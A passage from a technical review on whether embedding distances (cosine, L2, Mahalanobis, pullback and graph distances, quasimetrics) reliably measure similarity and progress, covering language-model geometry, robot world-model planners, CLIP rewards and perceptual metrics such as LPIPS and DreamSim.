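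Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where several kinds of regularization may each influence the scale of the coordinates in different layers. They do not prove this, but the rescaling argument applies exactly to many networks. ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so doubling its input doubles its output. If an engineer doubles the weights and bias that produce one hidden coordinate and halves the weights that read it, the network's outputs stay the same, but distances between embeddings from that layer change. Weight decay favours some scalings over others, but it depends on the size of the weights and not on what the coordinate represents.

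*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a larger freedom inside language models. Attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to each other, takes dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In standard attention, these dot products stay the same if any invertible matrix transforms the queries and its inverse transpose transforms the keys. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarities. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore discard different keys, and might then give different answers. This freedom does not affect the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and updates, so it is no objection to measuring cosines there.

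### The causal inner product

The output of a language model has the same structure as matrix factorization. The model turns the preceding text x into a context vector λ(x) and has a vector γ(y) for every word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp( λ(x) · γ(y) ). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that the probabilities stay the same under the replacement

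γ(y) → A γ(y) + β,  λ(x) → A⁻ᵀ λ(x)

for any invertible matrix A and constant vector β. The matrices cancel in the dot product, and β adds the same amount to the score of every word, which the normalization of the probabilities removes. A training objective that depends only on the probabilities cannot determine the angles between word vectors. (Weight decay and the network's architecture may narrow the choice. The architecture of LLaMA-2, the model in the paper's experiments, still allows separate scaling of the coordinates, because it multiplies each coordinate of the context vector by a learned number just before the output.)

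Park and colleagues therefore choose the geometry by a principle about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular. To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one such concept tells nothing about its value on the other. This leads to the formula

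⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The corresponding distance is the Mahalanobis distance with the vocabulary as its reference set. If A transforms all the word vectors, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the matrices cancel again. Mahalanobis distance thus removes the arbitrary scaling in any embedding space, provided that the engineer estimates the covariance from the transformed vectors.

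This formula is one of many that satisfy the principle, because perpendicularity fixes the angles between separable concepts but leaves one scale free for each concept. These scales determine whether "king" is nearer to "queen", which differs in gender, or to "roi", which differs in language. Park and colleagues set the free scales to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing the values.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also questions the evidence for the perpendicular directions. Whitening multiplies the vectors by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which gives every direction the same variance. In experiments with the model Gemma-2B, whitening made words for joy nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin" and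 a matrix of random, untrained word vectors gave the same pattern. When there are no more words than coordinates, whitening can make every word vector perpendicular to every other, as in the full-rank recommender, where every item is similar only to itself.

Whitening can still be useful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a network to break word vectors into interpretable features and got meaningful ones only after whitening. But perpendicular directions alone are weak evidence that a distance reflects meaning.

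### Encoders trained with a cosine loss

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues, in reply to Steck and colleagues, that the problem comes from the training and not from cosine similarity. CLIP and other contrastive encoders rescale their embeddings to length 1 during training. Stretching the coordinates would give most embeddings a different length, so it is not possible in these models. Bouhsine accepts Steck and colleagues' result for models trained on dot products and concludes, much as Kapoor and colleagues advise, that the distance should match the training objective.

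The reply is largely right, but its proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that changing the scale of the coordinates always changes the length of at least one item from 1. The two items in the example, when scaled to length 1, are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the coordinates by 1.22 and 0.71 moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1, but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would become 1.22. A real catalogue almost certainly has enough varied items to rule out every such rescaling.

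The proof also does not cover Stark's more general matrices. In 50 dimensions, a linear transformation has 50 × 51/2 = 1,275 degrees of freedom apart from rotations and reflections. Normalizing all 1,000 items in the simulation during training would impose only 1,000 constraints on length, so some of their cosines would remain undetermined. Normalizing the 20,000 users as well would usually determine them. CLIP normalizes both images and captions and was trained on 400 million pairs, far more than are needed to remove this freedom.

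*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that an encoder that minimizes the usual contrastive loss recovers the hidden factors behind the data up to a rotation or reflection, so its distances are correct. The proof assumes that the factors are uniformly distributed on a sphere and that the two members of a matching pair differ equally in all directions. *InfoNCE* (2024) allows some factors to differ more than others within a pair, but uses a modified loss.

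The choice of matching pairs therefore strongly affects the distance. If the pairs are copies of the same photograph with altered colours, training teaches the encoder to ignore colour, which may matter for a rule about fire. The resulting distance can be wrong for the rule even if it is unique. Text embeddings show a similar weakness. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package for analysing questionnaires, reports a cosine of 0.63 between "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot". Both sentences are about sociability, but they describe opposite kinds of people.

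### Distances pulled back through a decoder

Comparing predictions instead of embeddings also works for images if the model has a decoder. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, developed the idea for variational autoencoders. Let f be the decoder. A small step Δz from an embedding z changes the decoded image by about JΔz, where J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at z. The squared size of the change is

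‖f(z + Δz) − f(z)‖² ≈ Δzᵀ JᵀJ Δz

The matrix JᵀJ works like the inverse covariance in a Mahalanobis distance, except that it varies across the embedding space. It is called the pullback metric because it carries distances between images back into the embedding space. A computer searches for the shortest path between two embeddings under this metric, and the length of that path is the geodesic distance.

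If a coordinate doubles, a decoder that still produces the same images has half the derivative in that coordinate, so the distance stays the same. In the recommender example, the decoder turns an item's embedding into its predicted scores for the two users. This decoder is linear, so the shortest path is a straight line, and the distance is 2.83 for every scaling in the table, which is also the distance between the lists of scores.

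Arvanitidis and colleagues tested the distance by clustering handwritten digits. They trained a model on each of three sets of digits and grouped the embeddings with k-means, which assigns points to the nearest cluster centre. The F-measure, which compares the groups with the true digits, was higher for the pullback distance every time:

| Digits | L2 distance | Pullback distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
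| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

Their metric has an additional term for the decoder's uncertainty, which lengthens paths through regions without training data. Standard networks estimate this uncertainty poorly in those regions, so the team replaced that part of the decoder with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The results therefore depend on this replacement as well as on the pullback formula.

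*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proves when such distances are identifiable, meaning that all versions of a model that produce the same data distribution also give the same distances. Geodesic distances are identifiable if the decoder is smooth, never maps two embeddings to the same output and meets some technical conditions. L2 distances are identifiable only if the decoder's outputs form a surface without curvature, and there is no reason to expect this of a flexible decoder.

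To see whether this matters in practice, the team used two datasets, handwritten digits and photographs of faces. For each dataset, they trained 30 models from different starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model. They then divided the standard deviation of each pair's distance across the models by its mean. On both datasets, this ratio was lower on average for geodesic distances than for L2 distances, even though the decoder for faces did not guarantee a different output for every embedding. The ratio does not distinguish changes in overall scale, which a new threshold could correct, from changes in which images are close.

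Syrota and colleagues distinguish an identifiable distance from a useful one. A distance that is 0 for identical points and 1 for all others is identifiable but carries almost no information. Geodesic distance is more informative, but it depends on how similarity is measured in the data space. If that measure is the L2 distance between pixels, a shadow across the room can add more distance than a small flame. Each geodesic distance also requires its own search for a path, which is a lot of computation for a planner that scores many candidates at every step. Computing it also requires a decoder, which encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 don't come with.

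### A robot has only one encoder

The encoder in a particular robot has a fixed scaling, so its distances are definite numbers. Yao and colleagues accept this objection, but they argue that anyone making a more general claim about such distances must show that they are stable across training runs. For a safety rule, an engineer can calibrate the threshold on the finished encoder and ignore what another training run would have produced.

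The difficulty comes when someone retrains the encoder. The table extends Yao and colleagues' list of the quantities that each kind of change leaves the same. Its entries for the Mahalanobis distance apply when the engineer re-estimates the covariance.

| Change to the embeddings | Cosine similarity | L2 distance | Order of L2 distances | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Same | Same | Same | Same |
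| Equal scaling of all coordinates | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Separate scaling of coordinates | Changes | Changes | Can change | Same |
| Shift of every embedding by one vector | Changes | Same | Same | Same |

A new threshold corrects for scaling all coordinates equally, but it may not correct for scaling them separately. Suppose the recommender has a third item at (0, 1). The item at (1, 1) is at distance 1 from this third item and distance 2 from the item at (1, −1), so a threshold of 1.5 accepts only the third item as similar. Scaling the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5 changes these distances to 2 and 1. No threshold on the new distances accepts the third item without also accepting the item at (1, −1), even though the model's predictions are unchanged.

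## Planning towards a goal image: similar views and reachable states

The order of distances matters even more for a planner than for a monitor, which only has to put each scene on the correct side of its threshold. A planner compares possible futures that may all be far from the goal and picks the one with the smallest distance, so the order has to be right everywhere the robot might go. Engineers use the distance to a goal image both to detect that the robot has arrived and to estimate how far it still has to go. A distance that detects arrival reliably can still give a very poor estimate of the length of the remaining route.

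### DINO-WM

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, describe a planner that later researchers often use as a baseline. Its world model, which the granule and chocolate experiments also used, predicts the patch embeddings of an unchanged DINOv2. The user supplies an image of the desired state, with embedding z_g. For a sequence of T actions, the cost is

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T is the embedding that the world model predicts after the last action. The planner looks for a low-cost sequence with the cross-entropy method. It draws many action sequences from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to those with the lowest costs, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds before it acts.

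The team tested the planner on 50 pairs of start and goal states per task. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door, and in Push-T it has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. The table shows success rates with four encoders.

| Encoder | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, patch embeddings | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| DINO, one vector per image | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
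| R3M, one vector per image | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, one vector per image | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Patch embeddings probably help because they record where things are, which a single vector tends to lose. Zhou and colleagues trained DreamerV3, an earlier world model, without rewards. It solved every Maze and Wall task but only 30 percent of the Push-T tasks.

*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports lower success rates for DINO-WM than the original ones, which were above 90 percent. Averaged over several training checkpoints, the rates were 82 percent on Maze, 64 percent on Wall and 66 percent on Push-T. The method works, but the original rates seem to be at the high end of what it achieves.

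### Goal images for a real robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the same approach to real robot arms, using L1 distance instead of squared L2. The encoder had learned from internet video and stayed frozen. The team trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings and tested it in two laboratories that do not appear in them, with ten trials per task in each.

The arm reached a pictured position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65 percent of trials and a box in 25 percent. It picked up the cup and placed it elsewhere in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with the box in 65 percent, but for this task the planner received three goal images instead of one. The images showed the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place, and the planner worked towards them for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively.

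The intermediate pictures make the task much easier for the distance function. To move a cup across a table, the arm may first have to go the other way to fetch it, which can make the scene look less like the final picture. With a picture for every stage, the distance only has to give the right direction over a short stretch, because the person who chose the pictures has already planned the route. The planner also switched pictures after a fixed number of steps, so it never had to detect whether it had reached one. According to *V-JEPA 2*, working without the intermediate pictures would require planning over longer horizons, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

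### A goal on the other side of a wall

Suppose a robot stands half a metre from a long wall, and its goal is directly opposite, half a metre behind the wall. The only door is 10 metres away. The robot is 1 metre from its goal in a straight line, but the shortest route is about 20 metres. At the door, the straight-line distance to the goal is about 10 metres. If the planner looks 5 metres ahead, every plan that heads for the door ends farther from the goal, in a straight line, than the robot is now. The plan that ends closest by that measure is to drive up to the wall and stop.

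A planner that looks more than 20 metres ahead could solve this, because the cost depends only on where a plan ends. But it would have to find a route through the door among a vast number of possible action sequences.

This example uses the robot's true position, so a perfect encoder would not help. An encoder that responds mainly to appearance can make the problem worse. In an overhead image, moving the robot to the other side of the wall changes only a few pixels. In images from a camera on the robot, two corridors on different floors may look almost identical.

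The planner needs a temporal distance, the smallest number of steps in which the robot can get from one state to another. Researchers recognized this well before the current planners were developed. In 2021, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues gave their agent LEXA two alternative measures, the cosine similarity between embeddings and a network trained to predict the number of steps between two states. The learned temporal distance did better on tasks where a robot arm had to move objects. An arm fills much more of the picture than a small object does, so a general measure of similarity can reward the robot for matching the arm's pose in the goal image even if the object hasn't moved.

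### Measuring the error in a two-room maze

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* provides the clearest recent evidence. It examines LeWorldModel, a 2026 world model that learns its encoder and predictor together and plans with squared L2 distance. The test environment, TwoRoom, has two rooms connected by a doorway, and the picture from above depends only on the agent's position. The researchers placed the agent at every position on a fine grid and encoded each picture. They then compared the L2 distance between each embedding and the goal's embedding with the length of the shortest route to the goal.

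They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if their orders are reversed. For one goal, the correlation was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels of the goal along the route, but −0.17 over the whole maze. Some regions far from a goal had much lower costs than their surroundings, and in every failed run the agent got stuck in a region far from its goal.

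The embeddings still contained the agent's position. Isomap, a method that reconstructs a map from the distances between close neighbours, recovered the layout of the two rooms. Methods that use straight-line distances between all points folded the rooms onto each other. The researchers concluded that the embeddings lie near a curved surface, and that a planner should measure distance along it. This resembles the geodesic distance that Arvanitidis and colleagues computed with a decoder, but here a graph takes the decoder's place:

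1. Take a random sample of embeddings from the training data, and connect two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of the connection is their L2 distance.
2. Compute the shortest path through the graph between every pair of sampled embeddings.
3. To score a plan, link its predicted final embedding and the goal embedding to their four nearest points in the graph, and take the length of the shortest path between them. If the two embeddings are already close neighbours, use their L2 distance instead.

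The encoder, predictor and search method stay the same. The table gives success rates in percent. The researchers took each start and goal from the same recorded run, and "Steps" is the number of steps between them in that run.

| Task | Steps | L2 distance | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| TwoRoom | 50 | 65.9 | 100.0 |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27.3 | 94.6 |
| Reacher (moving a two-link arm) | 100 | 80.6 | 100.0 |
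| Cube (moving a cube) | 100 | 34.8 | 50.6 |
| Push-T | 100 | 12.8 | 27.9 |

Two further tests show that L2 distance itself caused the failures. When the researchers replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, so that every prediction was exact, planning with L2 distance solved only 84, 58 and 19 percent of the TwoRoom tasks at 25, 50 and 75 steps, while planning with graph distance solved all of them. Quadrupling the number of candidate plans raised the success rate with L2 distance by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

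Most of the gain from the graph came from measuring distances along the surface, rather than from keeping the planner close to familiar embeddings, where predictions are more reliable. When the researchers kept the links to the graph but replaced the path lengths with straight-line distances between the same points, success at 75 steps in TwoRoom fell from 94.6 to 41.3 percent.

The graph connects close embeddings without checking that the robot can move from one state to the other. If the encoder placed the two sides of a thin wall next to each other, the shortest path would go through the wall. Physical contact causes a similar problem, because a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as a gripper holding it. This may explain why planning with graph distance solved only 36 percent of the Push-T tasks at 100 steps, even with exact predictions. The starts and goals came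 from runs in the world model's training data, so the results do not show how well the method works in a new building.

### Other explanations for the failures

*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) suggests a different fault in the same world model. LeWorldModel's training pushes the embeddings towards a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same embedding. As a result, L2 distance also counts differences in directions irrelevant to reaching the goal. A new planning cost designed to address this raised success by up to 54.7 percentage points on two navigation tasks. The two explanations could both be true, since a surface can be curved and also vary in irrelevant directions.

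Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, attribute the failures to when the planner measures the distance. A planner may look H steps ahead but carry out only the first K before it plans again, so if it scores the state at step H, it may be scoring a state it never reaches. Scoring the state at step K instead fixed the failures in TwoRoom and Push-T. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because L2 distance still failed on distant goals with LeWorldModel's released settings, in which H equals K, as listed in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026).

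A planner can also add up the distances at all the predicted steps, which favours plans that arrive early. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) reports that this improved success by 8 percent in a version of the two-room task. Adding up the distances makes sense near the goal, but in the example with the long wall it would penalize the robot for every step of the necessary detour.

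The choice between L1 and L2 distance seems to matter less than any of this. Terver and colleagues compared the two with several search methods and found that L2 consistently did better. They trained their predictors to minimize squared error, so the result fits the advice to plan with the distance used in training. It is weak evidence about planners such as *V-JEPA 2*, whose training minimized L1 distance. Both are in effect straight-line measures, because neither takes account of walls.

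Terver and colleagues also compared search methods that follow the slope of the cost with methods that sample many plans. Following the slope worked well on simulated arm tasks in which the robot could approach the goal directly. It did very poorly on navigation tasks because the search got stuck in local minima, like the robot behind the wall.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested how well planners rank candidate actions. On Push-T, with five encoders from the DINOv2 and V-JEPA families, the candidates the planners preferred were worse on average than candidates picked at random. In one test, the candidate with the best score did nothing in 743 of 750 cases. However, the paper measured action quality by a distance between observations, which may also be a poor measure of progress.

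### Straightening the path

An engineer can also train the encoder so that L2 distance becomes a better guide. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, add a penalty for bends in the sequence of embeddings. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the embeddings of three successive frames, the penalty is

1 − cos( z₂ − z₁, z₃ − z₂ )

It is zero when the second step continues in the direction of the first, and 2 when it goes straight back.

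Straighter paths in embedding space could help a planner that uses L2 distance. Suppose an encoder places the frames of a walk down a corridor along 350 degrees of a circle with radius 1. The first and last frames are about 6.1 apart along the circle but only 0.17 apart in a straight line, so the planner would score the start as almost at the goal. If the frames lie in order on a straight line instead, every step forward reduces the L2 distance to the last frame. The steps can differ in length, because the planner only needs the distances to rank the frames correctly.

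The penalty on bends can make embedding paths straighter on average, but no encoder can make the path straight for every run. A robot that returns to its starting point sees the same picture again, so the path of its embeddings must end where it started.

Wang and colleagues compared unchanged DINOv2 patch embeddings with the outputs of a small network trained on top of them, with and without the penalty. The goals were at most 25 steps away, and the planner followed the gradient of the cost function and replanned after every action. The table shows success rates in percent.

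| Embeddings | Wall | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches, unchanged | 77 | 81 | 77 | 66 |
| With trained network | 91 | 81 | 97 | 79 |
| With trained network and straightening | 100 | 100 | 99 | 85 |

In the medium maze, nearly all of the improvement came from training the network to make the next embedding predictable. The straightening penalty mattered most in the U-shaped maze, where it raised success from 44 to 94 percent when the planner had to carry out a whole plan without new pictures. In heatmaps, L2 distance in the straightened space closely followed the length of the shortest route.

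The benefit was less consistent for goals 50 steps away. With an encoder trained from scratch, straightening raised success in the medium maze from 48 to 99 percent, but on Push-T success rose only from 29 to 33 percent. With the network on top of DINOv2, success on Push-T fell from 27 to 24 percent.

Straightness alone also does not guarantee good planning. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) found that LeWorldModel had the straightest paths of the models it compared on a cube-moving task, but lower planning success. An encoder could produce a straight path by representing the smooth motion of the arm and ignoring the cube. However, *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) added the penalty to LeWorldModel and reported clear planning gains on Cube and TwoRoom. The penalty seems useful when added to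 training that already captures the relevant objects.

### One-way steps and quasimetrics

Every method discussed so far uses a symmetric distance, but the number of steps between two states often depends on the direction. A robot can knock over a glass of water in one step and may be unable to undo the spill. A wheeled robot might drop down a ledge in one step and need 12 to return by a ramp, but a metric has to assign both trips the same distance.

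In MetricRL (2024), Reichlin, Vasco and colleagues aimed for a metric that at least ranks states correctly for each goal. They called an embedding distance-monotonic if, for any goal, a state that needs fewer steps to reach the goal is also nearer to it in the embedding space. This property is enough for a planner that only compares distances to one goal.

With one-way steps, even this can be impossible. Suppose that three rooms, A, B and C, form a ring with one-way doors from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. When the goal is A, room C is one step away and B is two, so d(C, A) must be smaller than d(B, A). When the goal is B, d(A, B) must be smaller than d(C, B). When the goal is C, d(B, C) must be smaller than d(A, C). For a symmetric distance, these conditions combine to

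d(A, C) < d(A, B) < d(B, C) < d(A, C)

which is a contradiction. No metric can rank the rooms correctly for all three goals, whatever the encoder.

A quasimetric avoids this contradiction because it need not be symmetric, although it must still satisfy the triangle inequality. Temporal distance does, because travelling from a to c by way of b is one possible route, and the shortest route cannot be longer. A simple quasimetric for the height h of a robot that descends one level per step and needs 12 steps to climb one is

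d(a, b) = max(0, h_a − h_b) + 12 · max(0, h_b − h_a)

In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained encoders so that the distance between two states' embeddings approximates a value function. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step it is not at the goal, so the total penalty along the best route equals the temporal distance to the goal, except that later steps are discounted. They learned these values from random recorded runs and tried both L2 distance and a quasimetric.

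| Training of the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Unseen mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next embedding | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Keeping successive states at distance 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| L2 distance approximates the value | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Quasimetric approximates the value | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The quasimetric did best in every column. The evidence is fairly strong for the wall tasks, which had 200 trials each. It is weaker for the mazes, which had only 80 trials and where the quasimetric had about seven more successes than ordinary prediction. The L2 version did worse than ordinary prediction in the mazes. The results do not show that the quasimetric did better because its distances can differ by direction. It also did best where the true number of steps is the same both ways, which Destrade and colleagues attribute to its greater flexibility.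 Performance fell when they trained the encoder on prediction and value together.

The discount makes distant goals hard to learn. If each later step counts 2 percent less than the one before, a goal 10 steps away has a value of −9.1. Moving a goal from 100 to 110 steps away changes the value only from −43.4 to −44.6. A small error in the network can hide that difference, so these learned distances, like raw L2 distance, are probably most reliable near the goal.

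*Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns a directed distance more simply, by counting the steps between an earlier and a later frame of a recorded run. The counts are accurate only if the recorded robot took a direct route. If it wandered for 40 steps between two neighbouring positions, the training label is 40.

For hazards, the direction of travel matters most, so AnySafe relies on a safety value function to account for it and uses similarity only to recognize the failure itself.

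### Detecting arrival and measuring progress

The TwoRoom results suggest that raw L2 distance can still work for an embedding predicate such as "the robot has reached the goal". Within 12 pixels of the goal, L2 distance ordered positions almost correctly. A threshold inside that range would work if no distant position also fell below it, so an engineer has to check for false matches throughout the building.

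When a task demands precision, embedding distance can also fail to distinguish a robot that has reached its goal from one that is only near it. Terver and colleagues observed a simulated arm that came close to its goal and then oscillated, because small movements there barely changed the embedding distance. Giving the world model the arm's joint and hand positions helped.

Wang and colleagues found that patch embeddings distinguished nearby positions well, while a single summary vector gave a smoother signal over long distances. For goals 50 steps away, they added a tenth of the summary vector's cost to the patch cost. With the network on top of DINOv2, success rose from 24 to 33 percent on Push-T and from 88 to 92 percent in the medium maze. These gains are modest compared with the variation between evaluation runs, but they support using different measures far from the goal and close to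 it.

### Goals in words: CLIP similarity as a reward

A goal may be easier to describe than to photograph, and with CLIP the target can be a sentence. In 2023, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues tested this in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy, a network that chooses actions directly, instead of planning with a world model. At every step, the reward was the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of an image of the simulated robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

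They also proposed a way to remove irrelevant parts of the image embedding. Let s be the embedding of the image, g that of the goal sentence and b that of a neutral sentence such as "a humanoid robot", all with length 1. Let p be the point nearest to s on the line through b and g. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖ αp + (1 − α)s − g ‖²

With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity, because the embeddings are unit vectors. With α = 1, only the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. The engineer can choose a value in between.

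The humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100 percent success rate according to human judgment. It placed its hands on its hips in 64 percent of cases and never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. Only the largest of the four CLIP models compared produced a policy that knelt. The best results also required more realistic textures on the simulated robot and a suitable camera angle, so the reward depended on appearance as well as pose.

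Reinforcement learning handles detours better than a short-sighted planner does. It maximizes total reward over time, so a policy can learn to accept low similarity for a while if higher similarity follows. For this purpose, the score mainly has to indicate correctly whether the agent has reached the goal. But training is also much more likely to find errors in the score. Over millions of steps, the policy can discover a posture or a view that CLIP rates highly but a person would reject, and the reward then reinforces staying there. CLIP's tendency to confuse certain pairs of images adds to this risk.

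Researchers have since moved away from raw similarity. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) shows a vision-language model two images, asks which better matches the described goal, and trains a reward function on the answers. A policy can still learn to exploit mistakes in these comparisons, as it can with the yes-or-no judgments in VLAW. The success rates for the humanoid are informative because people judged the final poses, whereas an average CLIP similarity would have measured only how well the policy had maximized its own reward.

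## Image distances compared with human judgment

A simulator can measure how many steps a robot is from its goal, but only people can judge whether two scenes look alike. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of human judgments about which of two images looks more like a third, and distances between network features agree with these judgments better than distances between pixels do. This is the strongest evidence that embedding distance can track similarity, but it is weaker evidence for using embedding distance in safety rules, which often depend on a single detail of a scene.

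### LPIPS

L2 distance between pixels is a poor measure of visual similarity. Blurring a photograph, for example, makes it look very different but produces only a small L2 distance. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which uses an existing image classifier such as AlexNet. At each of several layers, the classifier produces a grid of vectors, one for each position in the image. LPIPS compares two images in four steps:

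1. Run both images through the classifier and rescale every vector to length 1.
2. At each position in each layer, subtract one image's vector from the other's.
3. Multiply each coordinate of the difference by a weight, then square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, and add up the layers.

In symbols,

d(x, y) = Σₗ average over p of ‖ wₗ ⊙ (xₗₚ − yₗₚ) ‖²

where xₗₚ and yₗₚ are the two vectors at position p in layer l, wₗ holds the weights for that layer, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If all the weights are 1, each squared difference equals 2 − 2 cos, so LPIPS amounts to cosine distance. Other weights stretch or shrink the coordinates. Matrix factorization with a product penalty leaves this kind of scaling undetermined, but here human judgments decide it. In the AlexNet version, about half of the 1,152 weights ended up at zero, so LPIPS ignores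 those coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel image patch and two altered versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. Some alterations were blur, noise, shifts or compression, and others came from neural networks. A separate test set used the output of real programs, such as ones that sharpen videos or colour black-and-white photographs. The team collected 484,000 judgments in all and trained the weights to predict people's choices from each version's distance to the original.

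Five people judged each test example. If four of them preferred the same version, a distance that ranked that version first scored 80 percent. A typical person scored the same way would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, on that example, and random guessing would average 50 percent.

| Distance | Artificial distortions | Real programs | All test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 between pixels | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
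| Untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, all weights 1 | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet, weights learned from judgments | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, whole network retrained on judgments | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| A typical person | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Most of the improvement over pixels came from a classifier that was not trained on similarity judgments. Learning the weights added only about one percentage point. Networks trained on unlabeled images scored 67.2 to 68.4 percent, nearly as high as the classifiers, while an untrained network was barely better than pixels. Agreement with people therefore seems to be a by-product of learning almost any demanding visual task.

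Retraining the whole network raised agreement on the kinds of distortion it had trained on. But on the real programs it did slightly worse than learning only the weights, and the same happened with the other two classifiers in the study.

LPIPS scores within about four points of a typical person, but the human score is not an upper limit. A method that always picked the majority's choice would score between 74 and 85 percent, depending on how the disagreements are distributed.

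Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to stop people from comparing images by their meaning. They point out that similarity has many senses. For example, a red circle could be judged more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. They also showed people pairs of patches for one second each and asked whether the two were the same, to check that their results did not depend on which sense of similarity people had in mind. Methods that did well on one test did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93. This supports LPIPS as a measure of visible distortion, but it is little evidence that LPIPS would place images with related meanings, such as a burning sofa and a burning warehouse, close together.

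### DreamSim

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) moved from small patches to whole images. It focused on mid-level similarity, in features such as pose, layout, camera angle and the number of objects. The team used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce sets of three images from the same short description, one as a reference and two for comparison. People then chose which of the two was more similar to the reference. The team started with 100,000 sets and dropped a set as soon as anyone disagreed, which left 20,019 sets, each with at least six unanimous votes.

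The DreamSim distance is the cosine distance between long vectors, which the team made by joining the embeddings from DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP end to end. They then adjusted the three encoders with the loss

max( 0, 0.05 − (d_other − d_chosen) )

where d_chosen is the distance from the reference to the image that people chose and d_other is the distance to the other image. If the distances are 0.28 and 0.30, the order is already correct, but the loss is still 0.03 because the gap is smaller than 0.05. Training changed less than 1 percent of the encoders' parameters.

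On held-out test sets, the joined embeddings agreed with people 90.8 percent of the time before this adjustment and 96.2 percent after it. The best single encoders also agreed with people more often than LPIPS did before any adjustment. This is a strong result for embedding distance because the encoders had not yet been trained on human similarity judgments.

The 96 percent is not comparable with the 70 percent for LPIPS, because Fu and colleagues had removed every set on which people disagreed. A person would score close to 100 percent on the remaining sets. Removing ambiguous cases makes sense for training, but a robot still has to handle scenes that people find hard to judge.

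Fu and colleagues also altered the test images to see which properties affected DreamSim's choices. Removing colour, shading or the foreground objects changed many of them. Turning the reference image into its mirror image changed the fewest. An engineer who searches a photo collection may be glad of this, but in a rule about which way a vehicle is facing it would be a serious fault. (The team did not ask people to judge the altered images, so the test describes DreamSim alone.)

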